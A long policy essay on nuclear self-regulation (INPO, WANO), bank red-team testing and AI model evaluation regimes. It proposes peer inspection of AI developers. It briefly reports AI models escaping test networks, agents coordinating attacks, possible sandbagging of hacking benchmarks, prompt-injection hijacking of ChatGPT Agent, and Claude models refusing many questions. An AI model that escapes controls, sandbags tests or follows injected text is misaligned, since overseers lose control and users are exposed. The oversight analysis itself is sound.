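On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve is meant to release steam when pressure in the reactor's cooling system gets too high, and then close. Cooling water kept escaping through the open valve, but a gauge in the control room showed the water level rising, because boiling elsewhere in the system pushed water towards the gauge. The operators thought they had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power, and it was not damaged.

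The reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, had sold similar reactors to other utilities. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage a reactor's core, and asked the company to send operators clearer instructions. Another department worried that the new instructions would cause a different problem, and nobody settled the question.

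On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor running near full power. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They too saw the water level rise and cut the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

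The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident if Babcock & Wilcox had acted on it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at the company's plants, and it had not told its customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also disregarded warnings. Nobody was responsible for reading every report, identifying which other plants it applied to, and making sure those plants acted on it.

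### How INPO works

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, wanted strict government standards but doubted that obeying them would be enough. It recommended that the industry also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities were already planning to do so, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta in December 1979. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

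INPO belongs to the utilities. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its members elect a board every year, made up of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from member companies. Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that INPO has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry.

Utilities send INPO reports of failures, mistakes and near misses, including many that are too minor for formal reports to the NRC. INPO's analysts pick out the few that could cause trouble at other plants and send every plant a notice explaining what happened and why. The most serious notices include actions that each plant has to carry out. A notice like that after the Davis-Besse incident would have warned the operators at Three Mile Island not to trust the water gauge.

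About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some work for INPO, and others are engineers and operators from rival utilities. They watch crews in the control room, follow maintenance jobs, and check whether managers have acted on earlier notices. The visiting operators know which shortcuts people take on a night shift, and they bring ideas back to their own plants as well as criticizing the one they inspect.

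Each plant gets a grade from 1 (the best) to 5 based on the team's findings. INPO keeps the grade and the report from the public, which opponents later challenged in court. But once a year the chief executives of all the utilities meet in private, and INPO's president shows them how every plant scored. An executive whose plant is at the bottom has to face peers whose own companies would suffer if it had an accident.

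A poor grade can also cost a utility money. Utilities insure their reactors through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they own, so they all pay when one of them damages a plant. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy and that INPO's inspections affect the premium.

INPO has no legal power, whereas the NRC can fine a utility, order it to shut down a reactor or revoke its licence. The two bodies work closely together. In training, the NRC partly relies on INPO's approval of a plant's programme instead of carrying out its own review. They also jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026), which the country submitted to other governments under an international safety treaty.

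### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had known for years that the plant had serious problems. Its inspectors had given the plant poor reviews, and its leaders had repeatedly pressed the company's executives, who promised improvements but changed little.

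INPO pressed the company again during the shutdown. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that the operators' behaviour was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and that the company's reform plan did not address its management. The letter reached the NRC, which had to decide when the plant could restart. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chief executive had retired early. The plant restarted in April 1989, about two years after the shutdown order.

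Trout doesn't name the plant but is almost certainly describing this case when he writes that INPO brought down two executives by leaking damaging information to the regulator. Peer pressure alone had failed for years. It succeeded when the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant, and when INPO was willing to break its usual confidentiality. But the NRC might have taken longer to understand that the trouble began with the executives if INPO had not told it.

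### Hostages of each other

In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of why INPO worked. He argued that after Three Mile Island, every utility understood that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

That fear does not produce safety by itself, because each utility would still save money by cutting corners while others paid to protect the industry's reputation. Rees thought INPO solved this problem by creating a community with its own morality. Many utility managers had run coal plants and treated a reactor as another way to boil water. INPO, which employed many navy veterans, taught them that a reactor needed much stricter discipline and gave them detailed standards for judging one another. Managers began to feel ashamed of a bad grade, and the NRC could still intervene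 with those who did not. In later work, Rees and Neil Gunningham argued that the industry kept policing itself partly because it feared stricter regulation.

A shared reputation gives nuclear companies a reason to fix dangerous plants, but also a reason to keep the public from hearing about them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued Babcock & Wilcox, damaging facts about both companies began to come out in court. Trout recounts that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. INPO's confidentiality makes operators more willing to talk to inspectors, but it also makes it easier for them to hide problems from the public.

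### Did INPO make reactors safer?

No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is limited evidence that the industry became safer. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a common engineering estimate, the expected number over that time would be 0.45, and the chance of having none would be about 64%. The industry had its first meltdown after about 500 reactor-years. At that rate, about nine more would have been expected since 1979, but a single accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

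Smaller problems are common enough to count. In 1980 the median American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours (about ten months) of operation. By 1990 the figure was below two, and by 2000 it was zero. Reactors also produced more electricity, with the average capacity factor (a plant's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year) rising from 56% in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. It has mostly been above 90% since. The NRC's count of significant safety events fell from nearly one per reactor per year in the late 1980s to fewer than one for every ten reactors by 2000. INPO also tracked whether backup systems such as emergency generators were ready for use, and by the 2000s well over nine in ten met the industry's goals.

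Every utility joined INPO at the start, so there are no American plants outside it to use as a comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tried to model INPO's effect. The researchers credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but several other things changed in the same years.

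The NRC became much stricter after the accident. It ordered changes to equipment, training and control rooms, and put its own inspectors at every plant. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits these rules and their enforcement, along with the protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. The stricter regulation and INPO both began around 1980, so their effects cannot be separated by timing.

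Experience must have helped too. Many reactors were new in 1980, and new plants break down more often. Owners also closed about a dozen reactors between 1989 and 1998, including some poor performers, which raised the fleet's average performance.

Changes in ownership explain the later gains better than the early ones. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and specialist companies bought reactors from local utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that these changes raised output by about 10%. Most of the fall in unplanned shutdowns had come a decade earlier.

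In the mid-1980s, the average Japanese reactor had less than one unplanned shutdown a year, far fewer than the average American reactor, although Japan had no INPO. An industry can therefore become that reliable in other ways. The 2011 Fukushima accident also showed that having few unplanned shutdowns does not rule out a catastrophe.

The trade group NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) jointly credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a focus on the most important risks. NEI has an interest in praising all four, but the paper is probably right that they worked together. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, gave the strongest recent support for INPO's part when he told Camacho that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's. He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. If the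 NRC relies on INPO in this way, it could weaken the threat that made utilities listen to INPO.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the stuck valve in 1977, found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back water at very high pressure.

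The acid had been corroding the lid for years. Workers had seen rust and boric acid deposits, and the NRC had warned utilities about this kind of corrosion in 1988. But managers had put off changes that would have let people inspect and clean the lid properly. The NRC had also let the plant run some weeks past the date by which it first wanted an inspection. INPO's teams had visited throughout the period, but both they and the NRC's inspectors at the plant had missed the hole.

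Until then Davis-Besse had looked like a good plant because it rarely shut down unexpectedly and its official safety indicators were satisfactory. A company can temporarily increase a plant's output by postponing an inconvenient inspection. Inspectors from other utilities may also share the assumptions of the people they inspect, particularly when both have the same reasons to keep a reactor running.

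In November 2004 INPO responded with *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which asked plants to pay more attention to how managers treat safety when it conflicts with production. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the rust would be an alarm that staff have learned to ignore because it usually means nothing.

### Across the Cold War

The Soviet Union also failed to act on a warning. In 1983, tests on a new reactor in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers knew this, but the operators at Chernobyl, who ran reactors of the same type, did not understand the danger. On 26 April 1986, during a test, they pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowered the rods, and the reactor exploded.

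The Chernobyl accident also damaged the reputation of Western operators. Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity company, proposed a worldwide version of INPO, and in May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

WANO got rivals to join partly because its members were operators rather than governments. They discussed how to run reactors safely and did not need to discuss weapons. They also set up regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow, so a Soviet operator did not have to send its reports to the Americans first. Engineers from East and West visited each other's plants and later took part in formal inspections. The arrangement has lasted, and Gallier reports that INPO and WANO's Atlanta centre work with some plants in China.

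The international inspections were weaker than INPO's. Before 2011 they were less frequent, and most plants received no grade that other chief executives would see. Some countries' regulators were also too close to the industry to back the inspectors up. The inspectors looked mainly at how people operated and maintained a plant, and paid little attention to whether its design could survive a flood.

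On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. There had been warnings about this too. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment. In 2008 Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric, calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant's defences, and then commissioned further study. After the accident WANO began to inspect plants every four years instead of every six, and to look at emergency plans and some aspects of design. Japan's utilities created a stronger body on INPO's model.

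WANO is a good precedent for a narrow exchange between American and Chinese AI developers on accidents during testing, but a poor one for sharing lists of unpatched flaws or measurements of offensive cyber capability, which a government could use against a rival. Its history suggests that developers could start before their governments agree on much. But they would probably need permission from both governments, which control AI companies' dealings abroad much more directly than anyone controlled a British engineer's in 1989.

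### Plans for a standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning grew out of this proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. They had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

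FINRA is a private body, but the law requires most brokers to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI companies' plan has no government oversight so far. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His company competes with them, but his objection is reasonable. If three firms write the standards, they can choose tests that they can easily afford but that would ruin a smaller rival.

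Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes four conditions for effective self-regulation from the political economist Andy Hall. Independent experts must do the assessing, staying out must put a firm at a disadvantage, enough firms must take part to prevent free riding, and regulators, insurers or courts must back the system. INPO met all of them for most of its history, although its assessors were never fully independent of the industry. A standards authority could hire good experts, but the current plan does little to meet the other three conditions.

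Testing each model before release would also miss much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, because the break-ins happened during tests. More testing in badly isolated networks would create more opportunities for models to escape. INPO fits this problem better than FINRA because its inspectors examine a company's daily operations.

Other proposals rely on nuclear precedents more directly. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, repeats Rees's image of companies as hostages of one another and recommends the nuclear industry's response as a model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put dedicated examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. These examiners would be more like the NRC's inspectors than INPO's. Research on applying nuclear precedents to AI has mostly been optimistic, according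 to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). One of the review's practical suggestions is that developers decide before an incident which events they will report.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The closest AI developers have come to peer inspection was a trial in the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, then published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested two Claude models through the interface available to any paying developer. Both companies switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

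OpenAI tested whether the models followed the right instructions when some conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made things up, and schemed against their users. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but less well than OpenAI's reasoning models on jailbreaks. On questions designed to expose invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI warned against precise comparisons because it knew its own models better and had designed some of the tests around their weaknesses. Some apparent differences were also due to errors in the automated grading.

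The exercise showed that rivals can test each other's products. The companies published their results even though Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought that common software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic wanted the work to "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

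But the exercise fell far short of an INPO visit. Nobody from OpenAI watched Anthropic's staff run a dangerous test, read its incident records or asked what happened when an alarm went off. None of OpenAI's four groups of tests measured offensive cyber capability. There was no overall grade, and neither company had to fix anything. Because the results were public, each company also had a reason to choose its words carefully. OpenAI mainly concluded that the findings about its own models supported its existing research priorities and that its newer model was already better, which an INPO team would have returned to check.

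The table compares INPO's methods with what AI developers had by December 2026.

| INPO's method | Closest arrangement for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Screens reports from every plant | The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | No public sign that anyone reviews all the members' near misses |
| Sends notices with required actions | Guidance from the Forum | Nobody checks whether members follow it |
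| Inspects with engineers from rival firms | Auditors under the September 2026 accord | Each company hires its own, and the audits have no deadline |
| Shows grades to fellow chief executives | None | No common scale |
| Links inspections to insurance | None | Little cover for catastrophes |
| Can turn to a regulator | The EU's AI Office | No American agency with similar power |

### The conditions AI developers lack

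In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, at prices set by a state commission. A utility in Ohio lost no customers if one in Georgia ran its reactor better, so each could let the other's engineers inspect its plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic might learn things worth billions of dollars.

This obstacle is serious but may not rule out peer inspection of AI developers. INPO survived when many of its members began to compete in electricity markets around 2000, partly because customers can't tell which plant produced their electricity and don't choose a supplier for its control room routines. AI customers do choose between models, but rarely based on how well the developer isolates its test computers. Inspectors could examine that isolation closely without seeing how the company trains its models.

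The absence of a strong American regulator is a bigger problem. Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO until the NRC closed its plant, but AI developers hold no comparable licence that an American agency could withdraw. The government does have influence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears about cyberattacks had forced officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first for Anthropic's models and then for OpenAI's. But neither companies nor inspectors who want to use the threat of regulation can easily predict what improvising officials will do. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the September accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

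New reactor companies show the risk of relying on firms to volunteer for inspection. Camacho found that only one of nine firms in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled its rules for small reactors. Many of the newcomers come from Silicon Valley and have never run a plant, so they have not seen how INPO's advice can save money by preventing shutdowns, and they did not experience the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. AI start-ups would probably give similar reasons for staying out of an inspection scheme, and some could build a dangerous model long before they had much to lose.

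Pooled insurance could give AI developers a financial reason to accept peer inspection. Trout proposes that the government require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual that they own together. The mutual would inspect its members, charge careless ones higher premiums and fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for. Trout found that the policies available in late 2025 covered only small and medium accidents. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.

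A mutual insurer would work only if its members believed they might have to pay. With six members, one large claim could exceed their combined contributions, and the inspectors would have little past experience on which to base premiums. NEIL can start from the value of a reactor and the price of replacement electricity, but nobody knows the likely cost of an AI model having access to a hospital network for a weekend. Trout's proposal would still give every member a financial reason to scrutinize the others.

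The last missing condition is an accident that hurts the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for months, even to utilities that had nothing to do with the accident. The Hugging Face break-in was serious enough to alarm researchers, and *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together on attacks against several companies. But the consequences of the break-in have been less widely shared than those of Three Mile Island. California sued OpenAI, and a customer worried about OpenAI's precautions can move to Google or Anthropic. Still, the developers signed the White House accord and started planning a standards authority within months, so they seem to fear a shared loss of trust, though it is much less certain that this fear will outlast the news coverage.

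Trout gives another reason for developers to watch each other, even if they all mean well. When many people separately decide whether to release something risky, the most optimistic one determines whether it is released. Suppose each of six developers has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. An inspector who has seen five other companies make the same decision can warn the sixth if its safety case is unusually weak.

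### A first inspection scheme

Developers could begin peer inspections with their tests of models' offensive cyber capability, where several have already failed. A small team could visit each company twice a year, since methods change too quickly for INPO's two-year cycle. It would check which outside computers a test model can reach, what passwords and keys it can use, and who gets the alarm when it goes somewhere it should not. The inspectors should also set off an alarm without warning and time how long it takes someone to stop the test. This drill would examine the part of the process that failed when OpenAI missed early warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

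Most of the inspectors could come from cloud companies, banks and security firms, with former AI researchers to explain what a model might try. Current employees of rival developers could join for the parts of an inspection that expose no trade secrets. Security firms that run tests for several developers, as Irregular does, should not inspect tests they helped to run. These firms would need to submit their own incidents too, since, like Babcock & Wilcox, they may be the first to see the same fault at several customers.

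Between visits, the scheme's staff would collect reports of near misses and send out notices. After Gemini's test intrusions in May 2026, for example, they could have given every developer a week to block unnecessary connections, and inspectors would have checked at the next visit whether they had.

Each company's grade should go to its chief executive and to the independent board committee that the accord requires. The chief executives could see each other's grades at the regular meetings the signatories have agreed to hold. The signatories should also agree in advance which government agency to tell if a company gets the worst grade twice or refuses to fix a serious fault. INPO had to make that decision during the Peach Bottom crisis, after years of private warnings had failed.

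## Government testing of banks, telecoms equipment and AI models

Peer inspectors mostly watch a company work, but governments sometimes have experts attack the company or take its product apart to find weaknesses. British and European authorities test banks with staged attacks, and British officials spent years overseeing a laboratory that examined equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The United States now has a scheme for testing how well AI models can hack, but it is voluntary and its rules are secret.

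### How a CBEST test works

In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which testers copy the methods of real attackers and use them on live systems. Banks had long paid for penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system and report how they did it. But the bank chose which systems to include, and often left out the live ones, where a mistake would be expensive. The testers also used their standard methods, whether or not a bank's most likely attackers would use them.

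A test begins when a supervisor asks a bank to take one. The bank appoints a control group, a few people who keep the test secret from the rest of the bank, including its security staff. The control group and the supervisor agree on which services the test will cover, such as sending payments or settling trades.

The bank then hires an accredited threat intelligence company. Its analysts study the bank from outside, looking for leaked passwords, computers that anyone can reach from the internet, and employees who describe their work online. They also work out who would want to attack the bank. They use these findings to write a few scenarios, such as a criminal gang trying to send itself payments or a foreign state trying to stop the bank from trading. The supervisor reviews the scenarios and can ask the NCSC whether they fit what the government knows. Officials can therefore steer a test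 towards a likely method of attack without showing the bank any secret documents.

A second accredited company carries out the attack, usually over several weeks. If the testers can't get in, the control group may give them an ordinary employee's login, because a patient attacker would probably get one eventually. The control group can also stop the test if it endangers customers. Since the defenders think the attack is real, the bank finds out how quickly they notice an intruder and whether they call the right people.

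The bank pays both companies, and only the bank and its supervisors see the full results. CBEST has no pass mark, but afterwards the bank writes a plan to fix what the testers found, and the supervisor checks whether the bank carries it out. If the bank does not, the supervisor can order a review by an outside expert at the bank's expense or restrict the bank's business.

The Bank of England also publishes summaries that do not name any bank, and they repeatedly list the same weaknesses: poor passwords, employees with more access than they need, unpatched or badly configured systems, networks with too few internal barriers, and staff whom attackers can trick. Each summary covers different banks, so the repetition suggests that banks waiting for their first test learn too little from the others. It does not prove that tested banks ignored their results. The summaries also do not show whether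 a bank suffers fewer real break-ins after a test.

### The European version becomes law

In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a common testing method that drew on CBEST and a Dutch scheme. Authorities that use the same method can accept each other's results, which could spare a bank with branches in five countries from five separate tests. Most countries left participation voluntary. The Dutch central bank kept the staff who guided the tests separate from its supervisors so that banks could be frank with those staff.

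Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made such tests compulsory for financial firms that the authorities consider important enough. They must normally take one at least every three years. The attack must last at least 12 weeks. If the service under test depends on a cloud company, that company must cooperate. A firm may use its own employees as attackers, but it must use outsiders for at least every third test, and the most significant banks must always use them. The threat intelligence must always come from outside the firm.

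After the attack, the testers and defenders review it together and replay the steps that the defenders missed. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. The authority then issues a certificate, which other EU authorities accept, confirming that the test followed the rules. The certificate covers only how the test was conducted, so a firm with poor defences can also receive one.

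The first three-year cycle of compulsory tests runs until early 2028, so it is too early to say whether they have made European finance safer. They do at least prevent the firms with the most to hide from opting out, as they could under a voluntary scheme.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

Huawei began supplying equipment for British telephone networks in the 2000s. Officials worried that the Chinese government might use the equipment to spy, and in 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine its own products for the British government and network operators. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed high-level British security clearances. They could read the source code, the human-readable form of the software, which most customers never see.

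In 2013 a British parliamentary committee objected that the people inspecting Huawei's equipment worked for Huawei. The government left them on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, more control over senior appointments. It also set up an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with members from government, telecoms operators and Huawei. Every year outside auditors checked whether the inspection centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

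The first reports were reassuring, but in 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks from Huawei's equipment were under control. In 2019 it described serious and systematic defects in how the company wrote software. In the code for one mobile base station, inspectors had found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others.

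The inspectors also could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into a finished program did not reliably give the same result twice, so they had no simple way to compare the source code with the installed software. Someone could have altered the software without the inspectors noticing, although the NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state.

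Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but the board still gave only limited assurance in its report for 2020. The board had no power to order repairs or stop sales, but in July 2020 the government told operators to buy no more Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which would have forced Huawei to use chips that British officials could not vouch for.

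The centre shows that a supplier can pay for honest scrutiny of its own products, provided that the government has a say in who runs it and publishes the conclusions. Huawei paid for reports that were unusually damaging to it. But after several years of these reports, Huawei had still not fixed its software. Nobody examined Nokia's or Ericsson's products in the same depth, so readers could not tell how much worse Huawei's were.

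AI testers face a version of the code-matching problem. The model a government tests in June may differ from the one customers use in August, because the developer has trained it further, changed its safeguards or connected it to new tools. A testing agreement should therefore let officials check which version the developer has released.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the American order on AI testing, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June 2026. With help from other agencies, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days under Section 3 to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The agencies share their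 assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The same section describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the developer's secrets. Finally, the developer and the government can jointly choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

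The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Anthropic, for example, gave 150 organisations a preview of Mythos so that they could repair their software before attackers got anything similar. If another developer gave the government 30 days and its partners a further month, the public would wait two months. But 30 days is the maximum, so the government's period could be only a few days.

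An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, because he feared it would slow American companies in the race with China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. A European bank test takes 12 weeks, but a model works much faster than a human attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest cyber range in under six hours. Testers probably need most of their time to work out how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model and to read the records of what it did.

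Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that only part of the scheme is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the wording, but the NSA cannot test an unreleased model it doesn't have, so a developer that stayed out would probably get its label after release, when a warning is less useful.

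### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to show it to anyone else, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

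Defenders of keeping the document unpublished said that releasing it might harm national security and that it was still changing. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that some people in the industry had little idea how the process would work, and that open-weight models were exempt for the time being. The exemption is an odd gap, because testing an open-weight model after its release is too late.

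On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but said the standards, requirements and structure of the process should not. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them, and that members of Congress needed to read it before writing their own rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported the same day that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. The government still had not released the framework by mid-October.

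There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that had seen the tasks could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and avoid the label. The tasks might also reveal which attack methods the NSA considers most promising. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. The Bank of England publishes a detailed guide to CBEST, including who does what at each stage, and keeps only the scenarios and results of individual tests confidential. Banks therefore know how a test works, and attackers gain very little from the guide.

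A secret threshold could also leave a small developer unsure whether to contact the government at all. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests combining secret benchmarks with a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that shows developers whether they face a review. Computing power is a crude measure, since developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. It would be good enough for deciding whom to test, as long as the NSA could also require tests of smaller models that performed surprisingly well.

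The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. In a bank test, by contrast, one company writes the scenarios, another attacks the bank and the supervisor judges the result. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which gives it its own interest in what the models can do.

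The federation proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work for the Defense Department, assess the models before officials make the final decision. The centres have suitable staff and buildings and take no money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Without published criteria, a water company that gets no early access to a model cannot tell whether it failed a test or the developer preferred a larger customer.

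### Civilian testers in Washington and London

The United States already had a civilian testing programme. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a new institute in the Commerce Department test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and later renamed it CAISSI. In May 2026 the center signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026). By late June the White House was urging Meta to submit its models too, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

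These agreements work more like joint engineering projects than inspections. In 2025 CAISI's testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. They found two vulnerabilities that looked harmless because of OpenAI's other defences. The testers could take over a customer's session about half the time by combining these vulnerabilities with text that misled the model. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

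Executive Order 14409 gives the centre no named role. It lists NIST, the centre's parent, among several bodies to consult, while the NSA makes the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would put civilians in charge, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The NSA knows far more than a civilian centre about how states attack networks, but a civilian centre can talk more openly to companies and hire people without top-level clearances. The sensible division is probably for the NSA to contribute scenarios and for the civilian centre to run most of the tests, much as the NCSC advises on CBEST but leaves the simulated attacks to others.

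Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. Developers give it early access voluntarily, and it cannot demand a model or block a release. It differs from the NSA mainly in publishing results for named models and describing how it got them. When GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range, outsiders knew the test conditions and could judge how much the result meant, which they cannot do for an NSA designation.

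The table compares these arrangements with the older ones.

| | Bank tests under DORA | Huawei centre | US framework of August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test examines | The bank's defences | The supplier's code | The model's ability to hack | The model's abilities and safeguards |
| Who carries it out | Hired attackers, sometimes bank staff | Huawei employees with British clearances | Federal agencies | Government researchers |
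| Can the company refuse? | No | In theory, at the risk of losing British customers | Yes, but not the label | Yes |
| Who must act on the findings | The bank, under a repair plan | Nobody | Nobody, under the order | Nobody |
| What the public learns | Nothing about a named bank | A yearly report on defects | Nothing so far | Results for many named models |

Other governments are making their own arrangements. By 1 June, the day before Trump signed his order, the European Commission had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A developer may soon have to support half a dozen governments' tests at once. TIBER-EU dealt with this problem in finance by getting authorities to accept each other's results. That would be harder with AI models because each security agency will want to keep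 its best tests to itself. Governments could more easily share unclassified tests and let each country add its own secret ones.

### What happens after a bad result

As far as outsiders can tell, neither the American framework nor the British institute obliges a developer to act on what testers find. For many flaws this hardly matters. OpenAI had good reason to repair ChatGPT Agent, since the repair took little effort and the flaw put any customer at risk. The lack of an obligation matters much more when a model is too good at hacking, because the developer then has to delay the model, restrict it or spend months on safeguards while competitors release theirs.

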